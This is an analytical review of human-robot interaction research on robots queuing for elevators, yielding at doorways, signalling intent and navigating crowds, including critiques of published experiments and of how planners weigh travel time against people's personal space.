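The expectation that service robots will be submissive may be too weak to support this argument. As evidence that most people hold it, Babel and colleagues cite an unpublished manuscript and a review of how people and robots share physical tasks. In the elevator experiment, a two-sentence description led most people to expect the opposite. Even a firm expectation would not show that the arrangement is fair, because the customer probably minds if the food gets cold while the robot misses three elevators in the lunchtime rush.

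*The Human Behind the Robot* bases the opposing case on that customer. It argues that people tend not to give robots priority, but some robots act for a human who is somewhere else, and whoever holds up the robot also holds up that human. Passers-by often cannot tell whether a robot is acting for someone or how much depends on it. The paper concludes that in many cases, people should treat the robot as they would treat the person it represents. Babel and colleagues stress that they want respect for the humans behind robots, not rights for robots. They suggest public campaigns that ask people to imagine the delivery was for them. More radically, they propose giving a robot the benefit of the doubt whenever it's unclear whether it represents someone.

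Babel and colleagues asked 86 people about eleven written scenarios. People were 14 percentage points more likely to give way at an elevator to a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that lets someone attend remotely, when a user was connected than when no one was. They were also 20 points more likely to give up a parking space to a self-driving car with passengers than to an empty one. Babel and colleagues call this a bias because an empty car may be on its way to collect several people.

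It is only a bias if the empty machine is acting for someone with an equal claim. A telepresence robot with no user may be going back to its charger, and a car that is parking has probably already dropped its passengers off, so people could sensibly guess that these machines deserve less priority. People also answered the question about the empty machine before they saw the versions with a human, and the contrast may have encouraged them to change their answer.

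The last step of the argument is the hardest to defend. Treating a robot like the person it represents would give it that person's place in the queue, but no right to jump ahead. In Babel's elevator videos, the participant had called the elevator before the robot arrived, so someone who refused to let the robot go first was not necessarily treating it as an inferior. Still, the higher figures for a human courier suggest that status played some part.

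A human courier also has a claim that the robot lacks. People who hold the door for a courier may do so as much for the courier, who may be tired and have more deliveries to make, as for the customer. When a robot waits, only the customer is delayed, and waiting an extra 30 seconds at home is usually easier than standing that long with heavy bags. One survey respondent objected to giving way even to a robot with a human operator: "I would feel a little cheated as they aren't waiting there in person."

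Customers may not want the priority that others claim for them. The people in Kim's experiment also played the customer, waiting in an office while an app showed the robot yielding, cutting in or keeping to the order of arrival. Their average acceptance ratings were 5.59, 5.69 and 5.79 respectively, with no significant differences. Kim and colleagues write that customers found yielding and waiting in turn more acceptable than cutting in, but these scores do not support that. The scores also don't show that customers are happy to wait, because every clip lasted 35 seconds, so yielding or waiting in turn never made the delivery later. An experiment in which yielding delayed lunch by ten minutes would be a fairer test.

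If robots did gain status, people without robots would lose most, an objection Babel and colleagues raise themselves. Someone who owns five robots could wait in five queues at once, and a delivery company could fill an elevator lobby with robots that each had a customer's rights. Wages limit how many human couriers a company sends, but robots may become cheap enough to remove that limit. The company would save money by making other people wait, including older residents who depend on the elevator and can't stand for long. A robot shopping for a disabled owner has a much better claim to a place in the queue than one shopping for a rich owner who would rather stay at home, but the two may look the same to others in the queue.

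Medical deliveries are the strongest case for priority. Babel and colleagues suggest giving medical robots the same right of way as emergency vehicles, and people in NAVER's experiment also thought that urgency could justify pushing ahead. Earlier studies disagree about whether urgency changes what people do. In one, people remained reluctant to help a robot even when its task was more urgent than theirs. In a simulation, people stepped aside for urgent robots even though this hurt their own performance. A priority rule would also need strict control over which deliveries count as urgent, just as the use of sirens is controlled. Otherwise, every operator has a reason to call its deliveries urgent, and the robot in the elevator experiment already did so for a hot meal.

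For ordinary deliveries, going in order of arrival is a better rule than having the robot always yield or always get priority. People already seem willing to apply this rule to robots. In the survey, respondents put their likelihood of accepting a robot's place ahead of them in a food queue at 83 per cent on average, the highest figure for any scenario. Accepting a robot that is already in front is easier than giving up one's own place, but order of arrival only requires people to do the first. The robot should still let anyone who would struggle to wait go first, as a considerate person would.

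Building owners can also reduce the conflict by keeping robots out of the elevators at lunchtime or giving them their own elevator. NAVER's office building in Korea has separate robot elevators, so the company that wants the deliveries bears the cost. NAVER's laboratory is now working on robots that can share ordinary elevators with people.

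## A robot and a person meeting at a doorway

Going first through a doorway saves only a second or two, compared with as much as half a minute at an elevator. That leaves little time for a spoken request, so usually one person slows down or steps aside and the other walks through. A person who meets a robot at a doorway has to be able to tell from its movement whether it is about to come through. If either misreads the other, both may stop or both may set off at once.

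### How a robot can claim or give up a doorway

Jack Thomas and Richard Vaughan, of Simon Fraser University in Canada, built a robot that could do both. Thomas (2019), in *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, describes two versions of it. In both, whoever started nearer the door had the right of way, because they would normally reach it first. The first version, from 2018, worked like this:

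1. The robot drove towards the door at up to 0.5 m/s. When its laser scanner detected someone in its way within 2 m, it backed up 15 cm and stopped.
2. It waited 2 seconds on its assertive setting, or 8 seconds otherwise. If the person came forward in that time, it backed away and turned aside to let them through.
3. If the person stayed put, the robot drove forward, but it stopped if they came within 35 cm.
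4. If they then stepped back, it carried on. Otherwise it waited again, for longer on the assertive setting, and finally backed off.

The robot used the assertive setting on trips where it started nearer the door. But its software determined whose turn it was only after the robot and the person had blocked each other, so the robot could not signal anything earlier.

The 2019 version of the robot chose what to do before it met the person, by comparing their distances from the door. If the person was nearer, it pulled over well short of the door, on the side away from their path. If the robot was nearer, it sped up to 0.8 m/s to clear the doorway. It signalled each change of behaviour with coloured lights and chirps.

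### Who gave way

A different group of 20 people, most or all of them students, encountered each version. Each person carried paperwork from a desk 2 m from the door to a box 4 m beyond it, while the robot made the opposite trip. Then both went back, so the person started nearer the door on the first trip and the robot did on the return.

Everyone did this five times. In three rounds, software controlled the robot and people could react as they liked. The first of these took place before they knew what the study was about, the second after they learned this, and the third after the experimenter had explained exactly how the robot worked. In the other two rounds, the experimenter either drove the robot by remote control or told people who should go first.

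In the first study, people nearly always went first when they were nearer, and the robot let them. They were much less consistent when the robot was nearer:

| When the robot was nearer | 2018 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in which people gave way, if free to choose | 50.8% | 65.4% |
| People who always gave way | 6 | 8 |
| People who sometimes did | 9 | 9 |
| People who never did, unless told to | 5 | 3 |
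| Average time until both arrived, if the person gave way | 14.3 s | 12.8 s |
| Average time until both arrived, if the person went first | 19.6 s | 18.7 s |

The robot was slower than the people, so these times mainly show how long the robot took to reach its destination. Someone who went out of turn may well have arrived sooner, as Thomas acknowledges. Giving way saved time overall, mostly for the robot.

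Of the five people who never gave way to the first robot, two said going ahead was quicker, two said they had the right of way, and one was curious what would happen. Of the six who always gave way, four said the robot had the right of way, and the other two were thinking of safety.

Explaining the robot's rules did not make people more cooperative overall. After the explanation, four people who had never given way began to, but five who had always given way stopped doing so. Two of those five said they went ahead because of what they had learned. They had probably realised that the robot would back down if they kept coming.

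*Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction* (Vaughan and Thomas, 2019) says in its summary of the second study that people were "more likely" to respect the new robot's right of way. The increase was not statistically significant (p < 0.13), and it may be overstated. The reported percentages match 30 of 59 encounters in the first study and 34 of 52 in the second, although each study should have had 60. Thomas left out encounters that had gone wrong, and reports that in most of these the person and the robot had both tried to go first. If people had not given way in any of the eight encounters missing from the second study, the share in which they gave way would fall from 65 to 57 per cent.

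### Showing that the robot is giving way

A robot that gives way can still make people uncomfortable if they cannot tell that it is doing so. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, showed 102 people online videos of a robot coming towards them, with a doorway off to one side that both wanted to enter. The robot let the viewer go first in five different ways:

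| Cue | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Stop | Stopped abruptly at the edge of the doorway |
| Decelerate | Began slowing 1 m away and stopped at the edge |
| Retreat | Stopped abruptly, then backed up 10 cm |
| Tilt | Stopped abruptly, then turned 40° away from the doorway |
| Nudge | Stopped abruptly, then turned towards the doorway and back twice, as if waving the person in |

Viewers understood the retreat 85 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the stop and the nudge. They were least confident about the stop, perhaps because a robot that has stopped could be giving way, broken or about to set off again. The retreat was also the most comfortable cue, significantly more comfortable than all the others except the nudge. Slowing down gradually was no better than stopping abruptly.

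The robot gave way in all five videos, so a viewer who always answered "me" when asked who should go first would have scored 100 per cent. The percentages therefore cannot show how well people tell a robot that is giving way from one that is about to go first. The comfort ratings are more useful for comparing the cues, although the videos were silent and nobody was at risk of a collision.

Backing up also helped when people met a real robot. *Back-off* (Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler, 2021) compared it with stopping and waiting in an experiment with 78 people at a bottleneck. In the second encounter, people moved more efficiently when the robot backed up a short way than when it just stopped. By the third, they lost little time either way. People evidently learn what a stopped robot is doing, so a clear cue should matter more in a hospital lobby full of visitors than in an office where everyone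 meets the robot daily.

Backing up ten centimetres may not suit every robot. In *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, Reinhardt and Bengler (2021) had 50 people in virtual reality view robots of different sizes from different positions and adjust how far and how fast each one backed up. They wanted to adapt the movement to the robot and the viewer, because the same short retreat can look different on a large machine or from another angle.

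A robot that backs up also has to clear the person's path. Backing up worked in Hetherington's videos because the doorway was to the side. A robot that meets someone head-on in a narrow gap and backs straight up is still in their way, so it should move aside instead.

In *How to Make Nonhumanoid Mobile Robots More Likable*, Kaiser, Glatte and Lauckner (2019) tested how 29 employees of the engineering company Bosch responded to a box-shaped hospital robot heading for the same bottleneck, either alongside them or from the opposite end. The robot drove on, stopped for five seconds, or moved aside and stopped for three seconds. People liked it about equally whether it only stopped or also moved aside, and much less when it drove on.

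Observers who watched recordings saw the employees hesitate in 33 of 58 trials when the robot drove on, in 28 of 56 when it stopped, and in only 12 of 58 when it stopped and moved aside. So although stopping made the robot seem polite, it was not enough to make it clear that people could go. The employees knew that the robot would not hit them, and most had seen it before, so strangers might hesitate more.

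These findings suggest a flaw in Thomas and Vaughan's first robot, which backed up 15 cm on meeting someone, even when it had the right of way. Thomas intended this to acknowledge the impasse without giving way, but most of Hetherington's viewers took a similar movement as an invitation to go first. Some people who went ahead of the robot may have thought it was letting them through. The second version sped up when it was nearer, which removed that ambiguity and may explain part of the apparent improvement.

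### Signalling before the two meet

Roboticists call movement legible if an observer can quickly and confidently tell from it what the robot is going to do. To produce such movement, software can estimate how likely each possible intention looks to someone watching. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, use the formula

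$$P(g \mid s) = \frac{e^{-C(s,g)/\lambda}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-C(s,g')/\lambda}},$$

where $s$ is the robot's movement so far, $g$ is one possible intention, and $C(s,g)$ is the cost of that movement as a way of carrying out the intention. A roundabout route has a high cost. The sum runs over all the possible intentions $g'$, and $\lambda$ represents inattention. When $\lambda$ is very large, every intention looks equally likely to the observer. The software then favours movements that make the robot's real intention look likely, especially early on.

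The result depends on which intentions the software considers. Earlier work often used the robot's destination. In a hallway, the clearest way to signal a destination is to drive straight towards it, even if someone is coming the other way. But that person usually needs to know which side the robot will pass on, rather than where it is going.

Goyal and colleagues compared five versions of the software in a hallway 2 m wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a robot came the other way at up to 0.33 m/s. The researchers measured how long before their closest approach the person and robot were on course to pass at least 80 cm apart. They also asked people to rate the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales.

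| What the robot signalled | Passing distance settled | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 s before | 4.62 | 3.09 |
| Nothing deliberately | 0.28 s before | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| A side chosen at random | 1.22 s before | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s before | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| The side on which the two were already starting to pass | 1.63 s before | 5.75 | 2.52 |

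Signalling a side settled the encounter about a second earlier, even when the robot chose that side at random. But people were no more comfortable with the random choice than with no deliberate signal, and one complained that the robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". The two versions that adapted to the person seemed more competent, and the one that took the side the person was leaving free caused significantly less discomfort than the random choice. A clear signal does not prevent discomfort if the robot is about to get in the way, so the robot also has to accommodate the person. Because the adaptive versions both signalled and accommodated, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

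People did most of the work of avoiding a collision, even with the most helpful version of the robot, which did 23 per cent by the researchers' estimate. The version that signalled its destination did 9 per cent. The robot's low speed probably limited how much it could contribute.

People at doorways are often looking at their phones, so another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. The last version in the table settled these encounters 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot without deliberate signals, but people's ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly. Legible movement can evidently help people even when they are too distracted to notice that one robot is better than another.

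### When assertive movement seems aggressive

A robot can also move in a way that makes clear it is about to go first. Thomas's second study suggests that this can help both the robot and the person when the robot is clearly nearer the door and the person accepts that it can have a turn. When people gave way, the robot got through about six seconds sooner and the people avoided a standoff. One participant called the encounter "better than human" because there was no "awkward who's first" question.

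Other people felt that the robot had forced them to give way, and some of the most negative comments came from them. These encounters still counted as successes for the robot. One person in the first study and three in the second thought the robot should never have the right of way.

Thomas calls this reaction "Agency Alienation". On this view, the more a robot behaves like a member of society, the more people split between welcoming it and finding it presumptuous. Thomas distinguishes this from reactance, arguing that some people objected to being invited to treat a machine as a social being, rather than feeling threatened by the behaviour itself.

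Reactance seems a simpler explanation for the people who felt forced, because a robot speeding towards a doorway leaves them less choice. Thomas's explanation better fits people who would object to giving way to a robot however gently it moved. But the evidence that opinion became more divided is largely that three people objected instead of one, and average ratings of the robot hardly changed. The second version also differed from the first in its lights, sounds, speed and timing, so the study cannot show which of these changes people disliked.

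Speeding up is a likely cause of discomfort. In *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors*, Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem (2024) had 12 people with design experience walk along paths 0.8 to 1.2 m wide while an operator steered a small robot around them. Participants pressed a button whenever the robot's behaviour seemed inappropriate. Of 139 complaints, 59 were about blocking, 48 about accelerating and only 5 about coming too close. The complaints about accelerating mostly concerned safety.

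A week later, the same people watched recordings of these moments and rated twelve ways the robot could have corrected itself. On a scale from −2 to 2, moving aside and then stopping scored best, at 1.19, while carrying on scored −1.43. The participants had to imagine the corrections, but their preference matches what Kaiser found with a real robot.

In interviews, the participants only suggested changes to the robot's behavior, not their own. Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem take this as evidence that people want robots to be the ones that adapt. The evidence is weak because the participants had just identified each moment as the robot's mistake. They might have answered differently about a robot that was taking its turn.

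A robot with the right of way could avoid much of this trouble by showing early which side it will take, keeping a steady speed and giving way if the person keeps coming. It would lose some of the time that Thomas's robot saved by accelerating. No study has compared a steady approach with an accelerating one at a doorway.

### Asking someone to move without words

Assertive movement is harder to interpret when a person is standing still and has not noticed that the robot wants to pass. Knight, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *I Get It Already!*, gave 28 people word puzzles at a high table about a metre from a wall. A chair mounted on a robotic vacuum cleaner then approached the gap, steered by a hidden operator. Each person met it three times, and each time it made a different gesture. The table gives the share of people who moved out of its way:

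| Gesture | First encounter | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Turning from side to side | 0% | 44% | 60% |
| Moving forward and back | 44% | 0% | 10% |

At first, only the forward-and-back movement got anyone to move. People also rated it the rudest gesture, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and one person felt the chair was "charging me". Knight and colleagues conclude that a robot should be clear at first but gentler once people understand what it is trying to do.

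The order of the gestures could also explain this pattern. Everyone who saw a gentle gesture in the third encounter had already seen the forward-and-back movement, which may have taught them what the chair was doing. People also had little reason to move, because the chair got past in 30 of the 84 encounters without anyone making way. With only about nine people for each combination of gesture and encounter, the experiment was too small to show which explanation is right.

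Movement is also no use if the person is facing the other way. In *Out of my way!*, by Friedman, Goedicke and colleagues, a remotely controlled robot tried to get past guests at office parties. Guests moved in 18 per cent of cases when it blew air at them, 27 per cent when it also displayed a written request, and 57 per cent when it added a sound resembling "excuse me". The guests differed between parties, and some deliberately stepped in front of the robot to play with it. These figures are therefore only a rough guide, but they suggest that a robot behind someone needs to use sound.

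## A robot crossing a crowded hall: how planners weigh time against distance

A robot crossing a crowded hall has many possible routes, and the quickest ones often pass close to people. The planning software has to compare these routes, so its designers must decide how much delay to accept to keep the robot away from people, and express that decision as a number or a rule.

Suppose a robot can cross a hall directly in 10 seconds but would spend 4 of them within 1.2 metres of a person, inside what Hall called the personal zone. A detour would take 25 seconds and keep it clear of everyone.

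### Three ways to encode the trade-off

The designer can add travel time and discomfort together, with a weight $w$ on the discomfort:

$$\text{cost} = \text{travel time} + w \times \text{seconds too close}$$

The direct route then scores $10 + 4w$ and the detour scores 25, so they tie when $w$ is 3.75. With a lower weight the robot goes straight across, and with a higher one it takes the detour. The weight is how many seconds of delay the robot will accept to spare someone one second of closeness. Engineers call this weighted penalty a soft cost because the robot may still come close if doing so saves enough time.

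Under a hard constraint, the robot may never come within 1.2 metres of a person. It always takes the detour, whether this adds 15 seconds or 15 minutes, and it stops if a stack of chairs blocks the detour.

A designer can also rank the goals and allow some slack. Suppose speed ranks first and distance from people second. The software finds the fastest route, adds the slack to that route's time, and picks the least intrusive route within the resulting limit. If the direct route takes 10 seconds and the slack is 10 seconds, the limit is 20 seconds and only the direct route qualifies. Raising the slack to 15 seconds raises the limit to 25, so the detour also qualifies, and the robot takes it because it is less intrusive. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein have applied this idea to negative side effects, which are unwanted results of a machine's actions that its main objective leaves out.

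| Rule | Both routes open | Detour blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 2$ | Direct (18 against 25) | Direct |
| Weighted sum, $w = 5$ | Detour (25 against 30) | Direct |
| Hard constraint | Detour | Stops |
| Speed first, slack of 10 s | Direct | Direct |
| Speed first, slack of 15 s | Detour | Direct |

A weighted sum and a slack rule can lead a planner to different routes. Suppose the hall has a third route that takes 20 seconds, 2 of them too close to people. Under the weighted sum, this route beats the direct route only if $w$ is above 5 and beats the detour only if $w$ is below 2.5, so no weight makes the planner choose it. With a slack of 10 seconds, the planner does choose it. The difference matters to an operator who can accept a delay of 10 seconds but not 15.

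The rules also protect different people. A hard constraint keeps the robot a minimum distance from the bystander, however long the delay. Slack limits the delay for whoever is waiting for the robot, but not how close the robot comes to the bystander. A weighted sum sets no limit on either delay or closeness. If the detour took two minutes, the robot would go straight past the person even with a weight of 20. If distance were ranked first, with no slack, the robot would take any available detour but would still pass the person if there was none.

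Designers often combine the methods. In *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation*, Ginés Clavero, Martín Rico and colleagues (2020) used a cost map, which divides the floor into a grid and gives each cell a penalty for driving through it. They treated everything within 0.4 m of a person as a solid obstacle and gave the cells from there out to 1.2 m a high penalty. Within this high-penalty area, they added a penalty-free "cooperation zone" in front of the person so that the robot could approach and talk.

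In 100 simulated approaches to a person in a home, the share of time the robot spent in the personal zone fell from 39.9 per cent with standard software, which treated the person as an ordinary obstacle, to 7.8 per cent with the planner being tested. The task took 89 seconds either way. But the robot's closest distance to the person also shrank, from 0.68 to 0.57 m, probably because time in the cooperation zone, where the designers had decided that closeness was acceptable, did not count as an intrusion. The robot still came close, but it did so in that zone, which is reasonable if the person wants to talk to it.

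### When no route is acceptable

A hard distance rule can become impossible to follow even in a crowd that is not dense. If a robot must stay 1.2 m from everyone, each person closes off a circle of about 4.5 square metres. When people stand at random in a large hall, these circles block every route across at roughly one person per 4 square metres.

Moving people and fixed obstacles lower the limit further. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested a planner in a simulated factory with up to 50 people walking around. With 10 people, the robot kept about a metre from everyone and hit nobody. Above about one person per 60 square metres, it could no longer find a path outside the 1.2 m zone, so it moved closer to people to keep going. If the zone had been a hard limit, the robot would have stopped instead. With 50 people, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

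Trautman and Krause (2010) called this standstill the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a scene becomes complicated enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes pointless evasive movements, even where a person would get through. This can happen even if the robot's only rule is not to hit anyone.

One cause is uncertainty about where people will walk. The software predicts each person's position over the next few seconds, and the further ahead it predicts, the larger the area where that person might be. In a busy hall these areas merge and leave no gap for the robot. Many researchers therefore tried to make the predictions more precise, which does help when the crowd is sparse.

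Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains why accurately predicting people's paths cannot be enough. If three people walk shoulder to shoulder towards a robot, the gaps between them are narrower than the robot, so even software that predicts exactly where each person is heading will make it go around the whole group or stop. Yet people would move apart a little to let the robot through, as they do for each other. The software treats each person's path as fixed, when it depends on what the robot does. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also argues that a robot that does not account for cooperation will swerve widely rather than move in a way that lets people make room.

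Trautman's remedy was to predict everyone's movements jointly, including the robot's. The model starts from a separate forecast for each person, in the form of a probability for every path they might take, and then multiplies these together with a term for how well the paths fit:

$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z) \propto \psi(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n) \prod_{i} p(f^i \mid z^i)$$

Here $f^R$ is the robot's path, $f^1$ to $f^n$ are the people's, and $z$ is what the sensors have measured so far. The product includes the robot. The term $\psi$ makes a combination of paths less probable if any two of them come close at the same moment:

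$$\psi = \prod_{i<j} \prod_{\tau} \left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-|f^i(\tau) - f^j(\tau)|/2h^2}\right)$$

The value of $h$ sets how wide a margin people and robots tend to leave, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they keep to it.

To choose a movement, the software samples many combinations of paths, picks the most probable one and has the robot take the first step of its own path in that combination. It then measures again and repeats. With the three walkers, the most probable combination may have two of them part slightly and the robot pass between them.

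$\psi$ is a soft penalty on closeness that the model applies to people as well as to the robot. This gets the robot moving, but the robot then relies on people to give way.

### The cafeteria experiment

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea by sending a robot 6 m through the lunchtime crowd in a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Ceiling cameras tracked people, and the software considered the five most likely to collide with the robot. Diners in a dense crowd hardly noticed the robot at first, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

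The researchers completed 488 runs over about three months. An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither the robot nor the person was acting effectively to avoid a collision. Runs stopped this way counted as unsafe.

The noncooperative planner, which forecast each person's path well but did not model cooperation, was unsafe in 63 per cent of runs. Modelling cooperation reduced this to 28 per cent, even with simpler individual forecasts, and a version that also modelled people's likely destinations reduced it to 19 per cent. The noncooperative robot tended to creep along the walls to avoid people, but it could not steer precisely enough to do so safely.

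These figures overstate the benefit, because the planners did not face the same crowds. Of the noncooperative planner's 126 runs, 58 took place in the denser half of the range, compared with 21 of the 108 runs with the best cooperative planner. The published counts for each density allow a correction:

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe if it had faced the noncooperative planner's crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
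| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Cooperative, with likely destinations | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

By the corrected figures, the best planner was about twice as safe as the noncooperative one, whereas Trautman and colleagues report that it was more than three times as safe. The corrected figures rest on a handful of runs at the highest densities, but modelling cooperation had an advantage at nearly every density.

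A simpler planner drove straight towards the goal and adjusted only its speed. It was always safe, but it moved very slowly in crowds and made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre. The best cooperative planner was nearly as fast as human operators steering by remote control at most densities. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all the planners that could steer freely failed consistently, and even human operators found driving extremely hard.

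The experiment measured collisions avoided and time taken. Nobody asked the diners how they felt, and a run counted as safe even if several people hurried out of the way. The experiment shows that people will make room for a slow robot wearing a sun hat, but it gives little evidence about whether they minded.

### Crossing crowds since 2013

Robots can now do much of this with their own sensors. *HiCrowd* (2026) steers a robot by matching its motion to the flow of people around it. Its developers ran 20 trials in a science museum on a holiday, using a robot with a forward-facing camera and a top speed of 1 m/s. The robot often had to get around 10 people, but it had no collisions and never froze. However, a supervisor held a handle on the robot throughout, so visitors may have made way for the supervisor.

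*Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) reports tests in a gym, a subway station and a shopping mall, including a 109 m drive through the mall. In a simulated office, the robot reached its goal in 95 per cent of runs, compared with 75 per cent for the best of three rival systems.

Other researchers have tried to reduce freezing without relying on people to cooperate. *Frozone* (2020) predicts where a robot is likely to get stuck and steers it away beforehand. It is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and its developers accept that in denser crowds a robot is unlikely to avoid freezing entirely unless people cooperate. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) cites another approach, in which a robot learns to beep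 for passage, giving people some warning that it needs them to move.

Overall progress in the field is hard to judge. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities, or do not test the robot in denser crowds than those used to develop it. Simulated crowds can also be sparse. In *SNAP* (2026), success fell from 82.0 per cent with 10 pedestrians to 73.2 per cent with 16, but those 16 shared about 540 square metres of open floor, a far lower density than in the cafeteria. The task was harder in other ways, because routes were up to 30 m long and the robot, itself 1.5 m long, could see only a 5 m square around itself. Faster walkers caused it more trouble than larger crowds because they entered that square and reached the robot before it could react.

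### Choosing the weights by hand

Most robots at work today use cost functions that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. Asselmeier, Zaro and colleagues (2025) say in *Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings* that such methods dominate in industry because they are reliable and easy to integrate, and that learned planners do not offer the same safety guarantees.

Real cost functions have more terms than the example of the hall. Sharma and How (2024), in *Look Before You Leap*, wrote one for a fast robot stuck behind a slow walker in a corridor:

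$$J = c_1 \lVert x(t_f) - x_g \rVert^2 + c_2\, p_{\text{coll}} + c_3\, \rho$$

The first term is the squared distance that will still separate the robot from its goal at the end of the planned stretch. The second is the risk of hitting something the robot can see. The third is the risk of hitting someone hidden behind the walker, which makes the robot edge out and look before it overtakes. Sharma and How tuned the weights in a simulation, where the robot was fastest when it gave looking a moderate priority. When looking had too little priority, the robot waited for gaps to appear by chance, and when it had too much, the goal had too little influence on the robot's movement.

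In simulated corridors, this planner generally made people change course less often than three other planners did, but it entered their personal space slightly more often than one of them. Sharma and How say that passing so close does not usually make people uncomfortable. Neggers's corridor experiment suggests otherwise, because walkers rated a robot that overtook them lower than one that came towards them. The formula also has no term for comfort. Its weights balance time against the risk of a collision, so adjusting them cannot set how much a person's unease should count.

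Counting the seconds a robot spends within 1.2 m of someone treats a pass at 1.1 m like one at 0.3 m. A planner could instead use a comfort curve from experiments, such as Neggers's, to penalize closer passes more heavily. But the curve only describes how comfort changes with distance, not how many seconds of a customer's time are worth one point of a stranger's comfort. An experiment could measure that by having people choose between waiting longer for a robot and having it pass others more closely, then putting them in the place of those it passed.

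Engineers can also infer weights from how people walk. Trautman describes work on inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from recorded paths and looks for the weights that would make those paths the best choice. This saves engineers from guessing the weights, but the results reflect how people treat closeness to one another, and people may want a robot to keep farther away.

A single weight is unlikely to suit every task. Francis and colleagues treat safety, comfort, politeness and four other principles as separate objectives whose weights depend on context. They suggest, for example, that a delivery robot should keep further from people than a robot guide. Politeness would count for less if the robot were carrying an emergency drug, but avoiding collisions with people should count just as much, which is a good reason to make it a hard constraint.

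### Learning to keep a distance

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, from a score called the reward. The weight on discomfort then becomes part of the reward. Soualhi and colleagues gave a simulated robot 10 points for reaching its goal, took away 10 for hitting someone, and rewarded each bit of progress on the way. They then added a penalty based on a map of discomfort, with a peak around each person that fades with distance:

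$$r_{\text{prox},t} = -\lambda\,(C_t - C_{t-1})$$

$C_t$ is the discomfort around the robot at step $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight. The robot loses points when it moves into a more crowded spot and gets points back when it moves out.

They trained two existing navigation systems, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, with and without this term, and tested them among 15 simulated people. Each cell gives the result without the term, then with it:

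| System and scene | Reached the goal | Time within 0.45 m of someone | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, people crossing a circle | 83% → 87% | 11.1% → 6.6% | 11.5 s → 12.0 s |
| MultiSoc, people crossing a circle | 88% → 89% | 12.5% → 9.2% | 10.7 s → 11.7 s |
| AttnGraph, corridor | 72% → 74% | 10.9% → 5.5% | 13.4 s → 14.4 s |
| MultiSoc, corridor | 60% → 80% | 10.1% → 8.2% | 12.4 s → 14.5 s |

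The robots intruded less and succeeded at least as often, but they took longer. These averages also give a rough value of $w$ for each robot, the extra travel time per second of closeness avoided. It was about 1 second for AttnGraph in the circle and about 36 seconds for MultiSoc in the corridor. The MultiSoc figure is inflated, because the robot completed many more corridor runs with the new term, and the additional runs were probably the hard ones. Even so, the same $\lambda$ of 15 produced very different trade-offs. Setting the weight in a reward does not directly set how the trained robot will behave, so the designer has to measure its behavior after training.

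The formula helps explain why. The points a robot loses as it approaches someone nearly cancel out with the points it regains as it leaves, so passing close lowers its score for the whole journey only slightly. The small loss remains because the software counts later points slightly less than earlier ones. The term probably works mainly by giving the robot frequent feedback during training. Soualhi and colleagues also found that a very high $\lambda$ made the robot avoid narrow but usable gaps and fail more often.

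The researchers used circles for their discomfort map, although studies of people suggest that personal space is lopsided. When they tried a more realistic shape, elongated along each person's direction of movement, AttnGraph did worse, spending 11.7 per cent of its time within 0.45 m of someone, compared with 6.6 per cent with the circles. They suspect that the penalties shifted too abruptly when people turned, which made learning harder.

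More worryingly, even with the new term, the robots hit someone in 10 to 23 per cent of runs. The researchers calculated the figures for closeness only from runs in which the robot reached its goal, so those figures leave out the runs with collisions. Reward terms influence what a robot does but guarantee nothing, as Soualhi and colleagues say. A robot trained this way would need a separate safety system with a hard limit before it went near real people.

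### Choosing a route with a vision-language model

Distance is a poor measure of some kinds of intrusion. A robot that passes between a photographer and the person posing may stay more than a metre from both and still spoil the picture. Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can recognise such situations.

Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, built a vision-language model into a four-legged Spot robot. The robot first works out several routes that avoid obstacles and people's predicted paths, and groups them into three to six distinct options. It draws these on its camera image, and the model picks the one that best fits social conventions. A fast controller then handles speed and last-moment avoidance. This resembles ranked goals with slack, since the model chooses freely but only among routes already found to be feasible.

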